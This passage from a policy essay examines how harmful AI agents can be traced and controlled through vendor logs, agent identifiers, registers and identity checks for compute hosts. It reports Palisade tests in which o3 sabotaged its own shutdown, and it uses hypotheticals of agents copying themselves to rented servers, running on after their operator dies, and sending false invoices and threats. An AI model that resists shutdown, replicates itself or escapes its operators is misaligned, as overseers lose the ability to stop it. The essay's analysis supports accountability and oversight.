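Vendors can sometimes identify individuals. Anthropic traced a later espionage operation to a group probably based in Changsha, in China's Hunan province, and identified two members as undergraduates at a university in the province. It knew where one of them had interned and where that student was applying for a job. People who use an assistant all day may tell it a lot about themselves, so a vendor's logs could be more revealing than a host's.

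Outsiders can trigger these investigations without a canary. Anthropic removed an account used for Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers at the project All Eyes on Wagner. The researchers had already studied the radio station involved and could tell Anthropic what to look for. The dentist, by contrast, has one email and doesn't know which vendor to contact.

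Vendors presumably notice spies and large frauds more readily than small frauds. The invoice agent's requests would mostly look like ordinary work, since many honest businesses ask a model to write firm letters about unpaid bills. The vendor can't see that nobody ordered the repairs, so someone outside has to complain before it can detect this kind of harm.

### What an account proves about a person

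A vendor can tell from its logs that someone with access to an account sent certain text to a model at a certain time, but not who that person was. Anthropic reports that criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and that the vendor's records then attribute their activity to the key's legitimate owner. In one case, an attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks. In another, a French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against political parties and media organisations using only stolen keys.

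If police treated an account holder whose key was stolen as the culprit, they would be accusing a victim. The EU rules on electronic evidence offer some protection by letting a suspect ask the authorities to order records from a company. The account holder might use this to obtain logs showing that the requests came from an unfamiliar network address.

The account may also belong to an intermediary. Anthropic found that Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in ten days. Text from an agent whose operator had paid for Kimi could therefore have ended up in Anthropic's logs, under an account the operator had never heard of. A canary search at Anthropic would have found the text, but investigators would still have needed Moonshot's records to identify the customer.

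Other records can connect an account to a person more firmly. Police might find that the card belongs to the suspect, that someone regularly logs in from the suspect's home, or that the suspect rents the agent's server. Together, these facts are persuasive because a thief or reseller would be unlikely to produce all of them.

Investigators then have to establish what the person intended. In the hidden version of the invoice agent, the vendor's log would contain the man's instructions telling the agent to threaten people, which are much better evidence of intent than his name on an account. In the abandoned version, investigators would see from the log that the designer set up an honest repair service and that the false invoices began after her death.

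If the agent belongs to the web-design firm, the account would be in the firm's name, and its directors would truthfully say they knew nothing about the invoices. Requests in the log could support this if they came from two network addresses, one for the server the directors knew about and one for the server the agent had rented. The firm could then ask the second host to switch off the copy.

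## Agent identifiers and registers

Investigators can trace an agent only after it has done something wrong, and by then the logs may have expired. Several researchers and engineers want agents to carry a label from the start, so that anyone who deals with an agent can look up who is responsible for it. Unlike a canary, which works without the operator's knowledge, a label works only if the operator or a supplier attaches it.

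### What an identifier is

An agent identifier is a label for one particular agent. Other people can look up the label to learn about the agent or to reach someone responsible for it.

| | What it establishes | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Which agent this is | "Agent 4471" in a register |
| Credential | What the agent has permission to do | The key that lets it send email from an account |
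| Attestation | What software is running | A certificate from a sealed chip |
| Legal identity | Whom a court can summon | The web-design firm's entry in the companies register |

An agent can have any of these without the others. The man with the false name has given his agent a working credential for its email account, but no register lists the agent. TEE_HEE's chip could prove what code it was running without identifying any person.

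*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) explains why existing labels are of limited use. Online services give each customer an access key, but a customer has a different key at every service, so two companies that have trouble with the same agent cannot tell that it is the same one. Software can also send a name when it visits a website, but any other software can send the same name.

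### The "IDs for AI Systems" proposal

Chan and colleagues propose an ID for each instance of an AI system. An instance is roughly one chat session, with one user and one history. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them, so a single ID for the whole model would not distinguish them.

The ID consists of an identifier, which is a unique string of characters, and attributes, which are any information that goes with it. Chan and colleagues suggest that the first attributes be a document describing the system and its test results, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created this one or that it created.

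The company that runs the AI system for its users, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT, would issue the IDs. It would create one for each new user session and send it with the agent's requests, so that a website or phone company could see it. Auditors and regulators could obtain it later from records. Access to some attributes would be more restricted, and the user's real name might be available only to government authorities.

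A forger could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, invent one in the issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Chan and colleagues think existing encryption and digital signatures could prevent all three. But these methods cannot show that the information in an ID is correct, and it may be out of date. By April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described the model.

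Chan and colleagues describe a scenario in which a user's agent creates several sub-agents to make scam phone calls, perhaps through different AI companies. The phone company records each sub-agent's ID with each call. When victims complain, the police follow the links between the IDs to the original agent, and the company that ran it identifies the user. Chan and colleagues admit that the police might find the same person from network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time. The scammer could also choose an AI company that issues no IDs.

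Users gain little from giving an agent an ID, so the pressure to do so has to come from others. Governments could require banks to ask for an ID before an agent makes a large payment. Websites could limit the number of requests from visitors without IDs, and large companies could avoid dealing with agents that lack them. There is a precedent in HTTPS, which encrypts web connections and became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because HTTPS confirms which website a visitor has reached, and a fraudulent website can have it too.

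People who run their own agents have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest an automatic service for them, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free certificates for HTTPS, but they leave the details to future work. Such a service would issue IDs cheaply, but probably with little information about who requested them. For now, Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments with IDs, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and they think agents without IDs should still be able to use services.

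### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's act to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one agent from another by sorting AI software into lasting units that each pursue a coherent set of goals. Courts need thin identity to hold people to account. Arbel and colleagues argue that the law will also need thick identity, because it will sometimes have to penalise the agent itself, for instance by taking its money, and penalising the wrong agent deters nothing.

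They illustrate the problem with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude speed up their home internet. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service based on a GPT model, and sends a group of small Qwen models to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The Qwen models no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of Claude that approved the route. The FBI has a thin identity problem, since it needs to find a person who was careless or dishonest. Anyone who wanted to penalise the AI would first have to decide whether the story involves one agent or several dozen.

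There is no obvious way to count AI agents. Copies start out identical but may receive different tasks. A swarm can combine models from several companies for 20 minutes and then disband. An agent can also keep its name, memory and customers while its vendor replaces its underlying model.

Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a legal system that always blames Anna. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behaviour. If each twin is equally happy when either succeeds, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

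Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research as evidence that copies matter to some models. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs, and models that already resisted did so more often when told that the machine held their only copy. These results are a weak basis for legal rules because the tests used 2025 models in an artificial setting, and a response to one sentence in a prompt may not reflect a stable goal. Arbel and colleagues accept that outsiders can only infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, which may be misleading. They propose requiring agents to act through registered companies with human owners, which they call algorithmic corporations, so that a court can count companies instead of agents.

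Engineers have chosen simpler things to label. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, proposes tying an agent's identity to a security chip in its computer, because nobody can copy the key inside the chip. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, tie it to a web address. The choice of what to label determines what happens to the label when an agent changes.

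| Proposal | What the label follows | If the agent copies itself | If the vendor swaps the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | One session on a company's system | The copy gets a new ID, linked to the old one if the issuer notices | Part of the ID changes |
| Meunier and Major | A web address and the keys published there | Every copy that holds a key has the same label | No change |
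| Drake | A chip | A copy on another machine needs its own identity, unless the agent adds that machine's chip to the existing one | No change |
| Arbel and colleagues | A registered company | Every copy that holds the company's certificate acts as the company | No change |

A scheme that is good at telling agents apart can be worse at finding the operator, as the invoice agent shows. If the label is a key, and the web-design firm's agent took the key with it when it copied itself to a second server, the copy still carries the firm's label. If the label is tied to the first server's chip, the copy has either no label or a new one, and nothing connects it to the firm. The key is better for the dentist because she needs only thin identity.

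A label must be of the finer kind to show a model swap. Under the proposal by Chan and colleagues, part of the ID of the dead web designer's agent would have changed when the vendor replaced the agent's model. Someone might then have suspected that the new model was causing the false invoices. The other three labels would have stayed the same.

### One signed request, from agent to website to register

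Meunier works at Cloudflare, which screens traffic for many websites, and Major works at Google. Suppose the web-design firm uses their method for the invoice agent, which is about to check the dentist's website for faults.

1. **The firm publishes a key.** It creates a pair of linked keys. The agent holds the private key and uses it to sign. The firm puts the public key at a fixed address on its own website, where anyone can use it to check a signature but not to make one.
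2. **The agent signs its request.** It asks for the dentist's home page and adds three lines. The first gives the firm's web address. The second lists what the signature covers, when it was made, when it expires and which key made it. The third is the signature.
3. **The dentist's website fetches the public key.** The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, goes to the firm's address over an encrypted connection and downloads the list of keys. It keeps the list for later visits.
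4. **The website checks the signature.** The result is "verified" if everything matches and "invalid" if something is wrong. If the firm's address can't be reached, the result is "unverified", which is not evidence of dishonesty.
5. **The website decides what to do.** It can now recognise the firm's agent on every visit, and can admit it, slow it down or block it.
6. **The website's manager consults a register.** Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, describe a register as a list of web addresses. Each address leads to a "card", which can give the agent's name, its purpose, how many requests to expect, and an email address for complaints.

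A verified signature proves that someone holding a key from the firm's address signed the request. Meunier and Major state that the signature does not show who operates the agent or whether the agent is harmless. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. Meunier and Major designed the method for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

The register adds less than its name suggests. Contact details are optional, and a card is valid with a single entry of any kind. A register can be a file on GitHub, and the proposal does not require whoever maintains it to check that the cards are accurate.

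Someone who intercepts a signature may also be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the name of the dentist's website, it will work for any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours.

The method covers requests to websites, whereas the dentist's complaint is about an email. Her website's log might show that the firm's agent visited on Monday, but the signature does not prove that the same agent sent the invoice on Tuesday. Drake has drafted a companion proposal for email.

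### Status and use in 2026

These technical documents are all Internet-Drafts, working papers that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Most are individual drafts, including those on registers by Drake and by Guerreiro and colleagues. According to the IETF's notice on *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (2026), an earlier draft by Meunier and Major, such a draft has "no formal standing" in the standards process.

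The current draft by Meunier and Major, dated 1 September 2026, is further along. Meunier (2025) announced the first two drafts in May 2025, and an IETF working group has since adopted the work. The group is developing it, but it is not a standard. According to the blog post *web-bot-auth*, the group aimed to submit its standards for approval by 30 April 2026, so it is running late.

The same post reports that Cloudflare already checks these signatures and recommends that they expire after about a minute. Meunier and Major also mention operators who still send an older form of the signature, so some agents are using the method, but they add that most web requests carry no signature. Drake's registry is much smaller, with a little over 20 test identities in May 2026. An email service run by the same company accepts these identities and had 309 accounts then.

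### The case for mandatory identifiers

Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no chance to check its registration beforehand. Dishonest agents will show false credentials to people who don't know how to check them. Some customers prefer anonymity because they are buying something illegal, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and require businesses to check their registration. A business that failed to check might share liability for the harm.

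The case for a mandate depends on three premises:

1. Services can refuse unlabelled agents.
2. Harmful agents need those services.
3. A label leads to a person whom a victim or the police can reach.

Governments and industry have decades of experience with number plates, SIM cards and domain names, which allows a rough test of each premise.

Police can see when a car has no number plate, but a website often cannot tell that an unlabelled visitor is an agent, because a person using a browser has no label either. Meunier and Major warn that an unsigned request does not show whether the visitor is automated or human. Chan and colleagues suggest using CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites set to keep out automated visitors, but acknowledge that AI may learn to pass them. To refuse every unlabelled agent, a website would have to make its human visitors prove they are human. Banks already check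 their customers, so the first premise is much more plausible for payments than for websites or email.

Whether the second premise holds depends on what the agent is doing. A SIM card is useless without a network, so a government can enforce registration by telling networks to disconnect unregistered cards. But some countries don't require registration, and their SIM cards also work abroad. An agent can similarly move to a host or vendor in another country. It would have more trouble replacing the company that collects its money, but not every harmful agent needs to collect money. MJ Rathbun needed only a GitHub account and somewhere to publish a blog, and many companies host blogs.

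The evidence for the third premise is the weakest. Mexico required people to register their SIM cards from 2009 and repealed the law in 2012. According to the GSMA, the mobile networks' trade association, daily reports of extortion calls rose by 40% between 2009 and 2010, and Mexican legislators concluded that the law had wrongly assumed criminals would use phones registered in their own names. In 2016 the GSMA said there was no empirical evidence that compulsory registration reduces crime. The GSMA is not neutral, because its members bear the cost of registration, and extortion might have risen without the law. Still, the legislators' explanation is convincing, and it applies equally to someone who rents a server under a false name.

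Domain-name records matter more directly because the label in a signed request is a web address. In 2010 the research organisation NORC studied a sample of 1,419 records for ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system. Only 23% were fully accurate by strict criteria, though about twice as many met slightly looser ones. Since the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, registrars have also hidden many owners' details from the public. The dentist might therefore trace the signature to a domain name but be unable to find out who owns it.

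Company registers have a similar weakness. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing who owns it. Companies formed in the United States are now exempt from the federal duty to report their owners. An agent registered to such a company would have a valid label but no known owner.

Number plates are the most encouraging comparison for agent identifiers. In Britain a plate identifies the vehicle's registered keeper, who may not have been driving, but the law requires the keeper to tell the police who was. The police can also stop the car. However, criminals copy other people's plates, and an innocent keeper can be fined as a result. Chan and colleagues fear the same for agents, and advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence.

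Compulsory labels would therefore be most useful for agents that take payments and whose operators aren't hiding. If the web-design firm had registered its agent, and the copy still carried the label, the dentist could have reached someone who wanted to help the day the invoice arrived. The man who gave a false name would also register under it unless somebody checked. An unchecked register might even help him by making his agent look more respectable.

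### Labels that outlive the operator

An identifier can remain valid after the person behind it has died or lost interest. Designers can deal with this through expiry, renewal, a named successor or revocation, but no current proposal combines these well.

Keys can expire, but this reveals an absent operator only if a living person has to renew them. In Meunier and Major's example, a key is valid for 30 days, after which the operator has to publish another. If the dead web designer had renewed her keys by hand, her agent's signatures would have stopped working within about a month of her death. She would more likely have automated the task, as website owners do with HTTPS certificates, and the agent would have kept renewing the keys itself.

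Her domain name could also lapse. A stranger could then buy it, publish a new key at the same address and take over the identifier, because Meunier and Major recognise an agent by its address, not its key. They caution that control of an address does not prove the operator is "the same party everyone knows about".

There is no defined way to revoke a key. The operator can delete it from the published list, but websites go on accepting it until they next refresh their copies. Deletion also requires an operator who is alive and paying attention. If the whole list goes offline, websites must not treat its keys as deleted, because a brief fault at one company would then disable all its agents. Guerreiro and colleagues propose letting the keeper of a register remove an agent's entry and notify the websites that use the register, but notification is optional and the agent's signatures remain valid.

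Drake rejects revocation on principle and compares an agent's identity to a birth certificate. An operator or a registrar (a company that issues identities) can mark an identity as inactive and disable its chips, but a registrar that only suspects fraud must go through a dispute process first. An agent can authorise a second registrar in advance to take over its identity if the first has been unresponsive for about 90 days, but Drake has no such arrangement for an operator who disappears. Naming an operator is optional, and Drake leaves the handling of an operator's death to future extensions.

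Hood (2026) takes the opposite view in *AGTP Identifier Chain*, another individual draft, which requires every agent to name an owner. If nobody can look up the owner, the agent drops to the lowest trust level, "Experimental". This would catch an agent registered to nobody. It might not catch the web designer's agent, because her record would still exist and still name her, even if nobody answered for the agent. If her family took over the agent, Hood's rules would give it a new identifier, so services might not connect it to the old one.

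A better design would require a person to confirm every few months that they are still responsible for the agent, and to name someone to take over if they fail to confirm. If neither replied, the register would withdraw the label and notify the services that rely on it. The company that runs the model could be the contact of last resort. Chan and colleagues already expect services to report a malfunctioning agent to that company, which can shut it down without finding the user.

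Even then, withdrawing a label would not stop the agent. Suppose the web designer's payment company closed her agent's account in mid-June, when the agent had £900 set aside with its host and was spending £6 a day. The agent could no longer collect from the dentist, but it could keep sending threats for another 150 days unless someone else stopped it.

If an agent is designed to have no owner, naming a successor is pointless because nobody has control to pass on. An identifier would help only if hosts or payment companies could use it to recognize an agent they should refuse.

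### Privacy and sealed identities

An agent's identifier can also be used to track the person the agent works for. If someone's assistant books a clinic appointment, buys train tickets and renews a newspaper subscription, the businesses could match its identifier across their records and learn a great deal about that person without seeing a name. Chan and colleagues liken this to the cookies that track people across websites. They also worry that companies would rank users by their agents' records and unfairly refuse to serve some of them, and that an overreaching government could force an issuer of identifiers to reveal who was behind an agent. In an authoritarian country, a compulsory register of personal AI assistants would be a powerful tool for surveillance.

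Drake replies that the usual reasons for protecting anonymity, such as dignity and free political speech, do not apply to machines. This is true of a delivery robot, but much less true of an agent that speaks or searches on someone's behalf, because the person has those interests even if the agent doesn't. Drake's design still allows some anonymity. An agent can prove what kind of chip it has without revealing its permanent identifier, and registrars must delete, within 24 hours, their records of when they issued login tokens. The second rule protects users but hinders investigators, who usually arrive later than that.

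Meunier and Major recommend that a signing key stand for a company or a role, such as "news-aggregator-bot", and not for an individual. They also say their method is wrong for an agent that does not want to identify itself. This works as long as signing is voluntary. If websites began to refuse unsigned requests, people who wanted privacy would have to go through a large company whose key covered many users. The website would learn only the company's name, but the company would know what each user was doing.

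A register could also seal the owner's identity. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the shop sees that the card is valid and the bank reveals the cardholder only if the law compels it. A business would see that an agent was registered, and investigators could obtain the owner's name. But Arbel and colleagues also want ownership of algorithmic corporations to be public record, like land ownership. If that record is open to everyone, a business could look up the owner there despite the seal.

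Lawmakers could limit compulsory registration to agents that sell things, handle other people's money or act for an organisation. Private assistants would be exempt, though a court could still order a vendor to identify a user. The invoice agent would have to be registered under this rule. MJ Rathbun seems to have been a private individual's experiment, so it would probably be exempt, and the rule would not help Shambaugh.

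A sealed register is more useful for serious crimes than for small debts, because a court order to reveal the owner's name could easily cost the dentist more than the £480 invoice. The register could instead forward her complaint without telling her who receives it, as some domain-name privacy services do. The web-design firm would read the message and start looking for the second server, but the man with the false name would delete it.

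## Identity checks and other duties for companies that rent out compute

Even an unlabeled agent needs a computer to run on, so lawmakers could place duties on the host, which is usually a registered company, instead of relying on an operator who may be hiding or dead. They already place similar duties on banks, which must check their customers' identities and report suspicious payments.

### Four duties

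People often use "know your customer" for four different duties. A law could require a host to identify its customers, keep records about them, watch for misuse, or cut off service after a valid complaint.

| Duty | Hidden operator | Abandoned agent | Agent ownerless by design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the customer | Gives police a name, unless the customer deceives the host | Names the former operator | Names whoever rented the machine, who may have no control over the agent |
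| Keep records | Preserves logins and payments for a later investigation | Shows when the operator last logged in | Shows who set up the machine |
| Watch for misuse | May catch the agent before anyone complains | May catch harm that no operator is there to notice | Adds little, because the host can't see inside a sealed machine |
| Cut off service | Stops the agent until the operator rents another machine | Usually ends the agent | Ends the agent unless copies run elsewhere |

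A host can cut off an agent without identifying anyone. If the dentist in Leeds complains about the abandoned invoice agent, the host only has to find the right server and switch it off. Identifying the operator matters more if she wants her money back.

Identity checks could also stop an agent from renting servers for itself. Egan and Heim (2023) raise this in a footnote to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, and they want hosts to confirm that each customer is a legitimate legal entity. A host that asked for a passport and a video call might have stopped the web-design firm's agent from renting its second server. If the host had asked only for company details, the agent could have given the firm's, which it probably had on file. The host would then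 have had a record naming the firm, which the dentist needs.

An identity check at sign-up does not prevent or detect a customer's later abandonment of an agent. The web designer would have passed such a check. Her host, like the keeper of a register, would have needed a person to confirm from time to time that someone was still responsible for the agent. An emailed link would not be enough, because the agent could click it.

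### The American proposal

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a detailed proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. It would have applied to American companies that sell "infrastructure as a service", meaning computers on which customers can run software of their choice. The proposal covered small virtual servers, free trials and proxy services, but not domain registration.

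Hosts would have had to collect every customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means and source of payment, and the network addresses used to manage the account. They would also have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, including any foreigner who controlled a corporate customer or owned at least 25% of it. Each host could have chosen its own methods, but it would have had to say what it would do when a check failed, such as refusing to open the account.

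The proposal required hosts to keep records for two years after someone last used the account or closed it. This rule works better for ordinary customers than for abandoned agents, because if nobody logs in for two years, the host could delete the operator's details while a profitable agent is still running.

The cut-off duty mainly concerned foreign resellers. If a host received evidence that a reseller wasn't checking its customers, or that its accounts were involved in cyberattacks, the host had to end the relationship within 30 days. It also had to close the accounts involved in the attacks. At ten false invoices a day, the invoice agent would send 300 before the 30-day deadline.

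Knowing violations could have led to criminal penalties under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for a wilful violation. Unintentional violations were more likely to lead to a civil penalty.

The proposal would have covered the man with the false name if he rented an American server from Britain. But if he said he was American, the host would only have had to record his details, not verify them. The Commerce Department asked the public whether hosts could reliably tell foreign customers from American ones. The man's model vendor would probably have had no duty to check him, because a customer who sends text to a model is not running software on the vendor's machines.

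The department does not appear to have made the rule final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on two presidential orders, and President Trump revoked the later one, Executive Order 14110, on 20 January 2025, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by CustomsMobile. The basic identity check came from the earlier order, so it may still have a legal basis. But the requirement that foreign resellers check their customers came from the revoked order. Without that requirement, a criminal could avoid the identity check by renting an American server through a careless reseller abroad.

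### Later bills in Congress

Congress has since concentrated on China's access to advanced chips. American law stops Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips but lets them rent the same chips through the cloud (Tan, *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026). The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department regulate these rentals as it regulates exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). It had not become law by 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

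This bill would not cover the invoice agent, which runs on an ordinary server and does not need an export-controlled chip. A draft U.S. House bill by Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2026) comes closer to covering it. The draft would give the Commerce Department 180 days to issue rules requiring American hosts to verify their foreign customers. Its title refers to training AI models, but the duty to verify would apply however little computation a customer uses.

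Gottheimer also sponsored the Cloud Security Act, which would let companies voluntarily report customers associated with American adversaries to the government. Office of Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026) says that current law generally prohibits companies from giving the government customers' content or records, so a host that reports a suspicion takes a legal risk. The bill's co-sponsor, John Moolenaar, said it would require companies to verify their users' identities, but the rest of the announcement describes only voluntary reporting. The bill was introduced on 30 June, according to U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026).

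The Commerce Department may also act without a new law. Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule* (2026) relays a report from August that the department was working on controls for Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in countries such as Thailand and Singapore. Like the Remote Access Security Act, such a rule would concern large amounts of computing power used by known companies.

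### European duties to respond

European Union law focuses more on what a host does after a complaint. The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires hosts to give anyone a way to report illegal content. A host that knows about illegal content and fails to act can lose its protection from liability. Fines under the act can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The act doesn't require hosts to verify who is renting a server, and it bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor customers.

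The bakery in Lyon could use this procedure to report the invoice agent to its German host. But a report counts as giving the host knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. The host, like the model vendor, can't tell that nobody ordered the repair, though the threats would be easier to recognise as illegal.

Domain registrars have a stronger duty to identify customers. The NIS2 directive, an EU law on cybersecurity, requires them to collect and verify each domain owner's name, email address and phone number, and to answer justified requests for this information within 72 hours. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to put the directive into national law, and many were late. If the invoice agent has its own web address, the registrar may know more about the operator than the host does.

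### How much computation an agent needs

Several proposals for hosts apply only to customers who use enormous amounts of computation. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. A customer approaching that level would have to identify its directors and main owners and explain its purpose. The host would watch for changes in how much computing power the customer used and report to the government any customer who matched a high-risk profile.

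The threshold is high because Egan and Heim wanted to find companies training the most capable models without burdening everyone else. Their scheme also excludes the computation needed to run a finished model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a later paper on which Heim also worked, likewise focuses on frontier AI. It gives hosts the roles of securing systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules. Verification includes measuring a customer's total computation and determining whether the customer is training or running a model.

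An agent falls far below any such threshold. Executive Order 14110 used an interim figure of 10²⁶ operations for its reports on AI training. A language model performs roughly two operations per active parameter for each token, a word or part of a word, that it processes. Kimi K2.5 has about 32 billion active parameters. If the invoice agent used that model to process 10 million tokens a day, which is generous for a business of its size, its yearly total would be:

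2 × 32 billion × 10 million × 365 ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁰ operations

At that rate the agent would take about 430,000 years to reach the threshold. An operator who avoided vendors by renting a server with eight AI chips would use more. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations a second, about the speed of Nvidia's H100, and never paused, the total would be:

8 × 10¹⁵ × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year

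This server would still need about 400 years.

Lowering the threshold a thousandfold would catch the eight-chip server after about five months, along with many universities and small companies. The agent that used a vendor would still take more than 400 years to reach it. Egan and Heim describe how bank customers split up transactions to stay below the $10,000 level at which American banks had to report them, but the operator of a single agent wouldn't need to split anything.

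A rule meant for agents therefore can't depend on the amount of computation. It could apply to every account, as the Commerce Department's identity check would have done for foreign customers. Or it could require a host to verify a customer only after a credible complaint that the customer had caused harm. The second approach would cost much less and affect fewer people, but the check would alert dishonest operators, who could then leave.

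### Can the host find out who is paying?

The argument for putting duties on hosts has three premises: every agent runs on someone's machine, the machine's owner can find out who is paying, and the owner can act at a bearable cost.

An agent has to run on a machine, but the machine may not belong to a company that a regulator can supervise. On a marketplace such as Akash, strangers rent out their own computers. The Commerce Department's definition of a provider included any American who offers this kind of service, so a student with a spare machine would apparently have needed a written programme for identifying customers. Putting the duty on the marketplace would be more practical, if a company runs it. When an agent runs on a hijacked machine, the owner has no customer to identify.

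The second premise is weaker. Companies told the Commerce Department that hosts normally ask for an email address and a payment method, and neither has to reveal a person's name. A prepaid card may have no named holder, and with cryptocurrency, the "source of payment" in the host's records might be only a wallet address. Tan adds that customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies and use virtual private networks to disguise their location. Some companies that responded to the department thought identity checks would fail because cybercriminals know how to avoid them.

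Asking customers for identity documents would make false names harder to use. The man behind the hidden invoice agent would need a convincing forgery, a stolen identity, or someone willing to open the account for him, all of which cost money. If someone had opened it for him, police could find that person and ask who it was for. An identity check may therefore help an investigation even when the name on the account is not the operator's.

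Resellers are harder to regulate because the original host may have no contact with the person using its machine. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, objected that the Commerce Department had ignored how little access some providers have to customer information. This is a good reason to put the duty on whichever company signs up the final customer, and to make the larger host stop supplying resellers that don't comply. The department proposed roughly this, but the reseller part lost its legal basis in 2025.

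Experience with banks suggests that hosts would not comply without enforcement. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act, and Egan and Heim say few institutions complied. Reports increased sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Some customers also became more evasive, so the increase does not show how much crime the rules prevented.

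### Hosts that ignore complaints

"Bulletproof" hosts rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. Ronen Ahdut of the security company Cynet, quoted in ITPro's *A major ransomware hosting provider just got hit US with sanctions*, says these hosts offer anonymous servers, keep no logs and accept cryptocurrency. They would presumably also ignore a duty to identify customers, so governments have tried sanctions and raids.

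The European Union imposed sanctions on the British-registered host Stark Industries on 20 May 2025. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* shows that the company had begun moving its Russian infrastructure to another firm by 10 April. On 8 May, Moldovan and EU media, citing leaked documents, reported that the sanctions would include the brothers behind Stark, Iurie and Ivan Neculiti. The brothers then moved many of its network addresses to a new Moldovan company, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025). By late June, Stark had a new name, THE.Hosting, and a Dutch company called WorkTitans. GreyNoise's *Stark Industries Shell Game* concludes that these changes made months of work by regulators largely pointless.

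Recorded Future could still link most of the new companies' infrastructure to Stark, and a reused phone number connected the Moldovan company to the brothers. Dutch financial crime investigators raided the successor on 22 May 2026, according to NameOcean's *When a Rebrand Isn't Enough* (2026). By then the business had kept running for a year after the sanctions.

The United States sanctioned another host, Aeza Group, on 1 July 2025 for serving ransomware gangs and sellers of password-stealing software, according to Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge*. Silent Push found a new network, created nine days later, that soon held more than 2,100 addresses and may have been connected to Aeza. In November, the United States, Britain and Australia extended the sanctions to Hypercore, a British front company for Aeza, and to supporting companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan,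 according to TechRadar's *Another bulletproof hosting service has been locked down by global law forces*.

These cases are good evidence that a host can survive sanctions by changing its name, especially with 12 days' warning, but weaker evidence about whether sanctions reduce crime. Stark may have lost customers or charged more while its network addresses moved. To measure how much crime sanctions displace, researchers would have to count attacks by the host's customers before and after the sanctions and look for matching increases at other hosts.

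Recorded Future (2025) measures malicious activity relative to the number of addresses a host controls. If 200 of a small host's 1,000 addresses are involved in attacks, its rate is 20%. A large cloud company with 2,000 such addresses out of a million has ten times as many, but its rate is only 0.2%. Regulators could use these rates to decide which hosts to inspect first, and to check whether malicious activity rises at other hosts after a raid.

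Displacement works differently for agents. Stark's owners moved the business, so many of its customers may not have had to do anything. The man behind the hidden invoice agent could move it in an afternoon by copying its files to another server. Nobody would move the abandoned agent, so unless it could rent a server without help, the first host to cut it off would shut it down for good.

Most of the agents in the recorded cases ran on machines belonging to ordinary companies that care about their reputations and respond to complaints. If those companies checked identities, some hidden operators would switch to bulletproof hosts, which ignore complaints. They would probably pay more there, and mail companies might block messages from a host with a bad record. A fake invoice sent from such a host would then not reach its target, even if nobody had identified the sender.

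### Cost, small firms and privacy

The Commerce Department estimated that its rule would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range is wide because the department didn't know how many companies resell computing power. The low estimate assumed 25 affected companies, at an average of about $11,000 each, and the high estimate assumed 1,837, at about $93,000 each. The high estimate includes every American telecommunications reseller, although the department thought most would not be affected.

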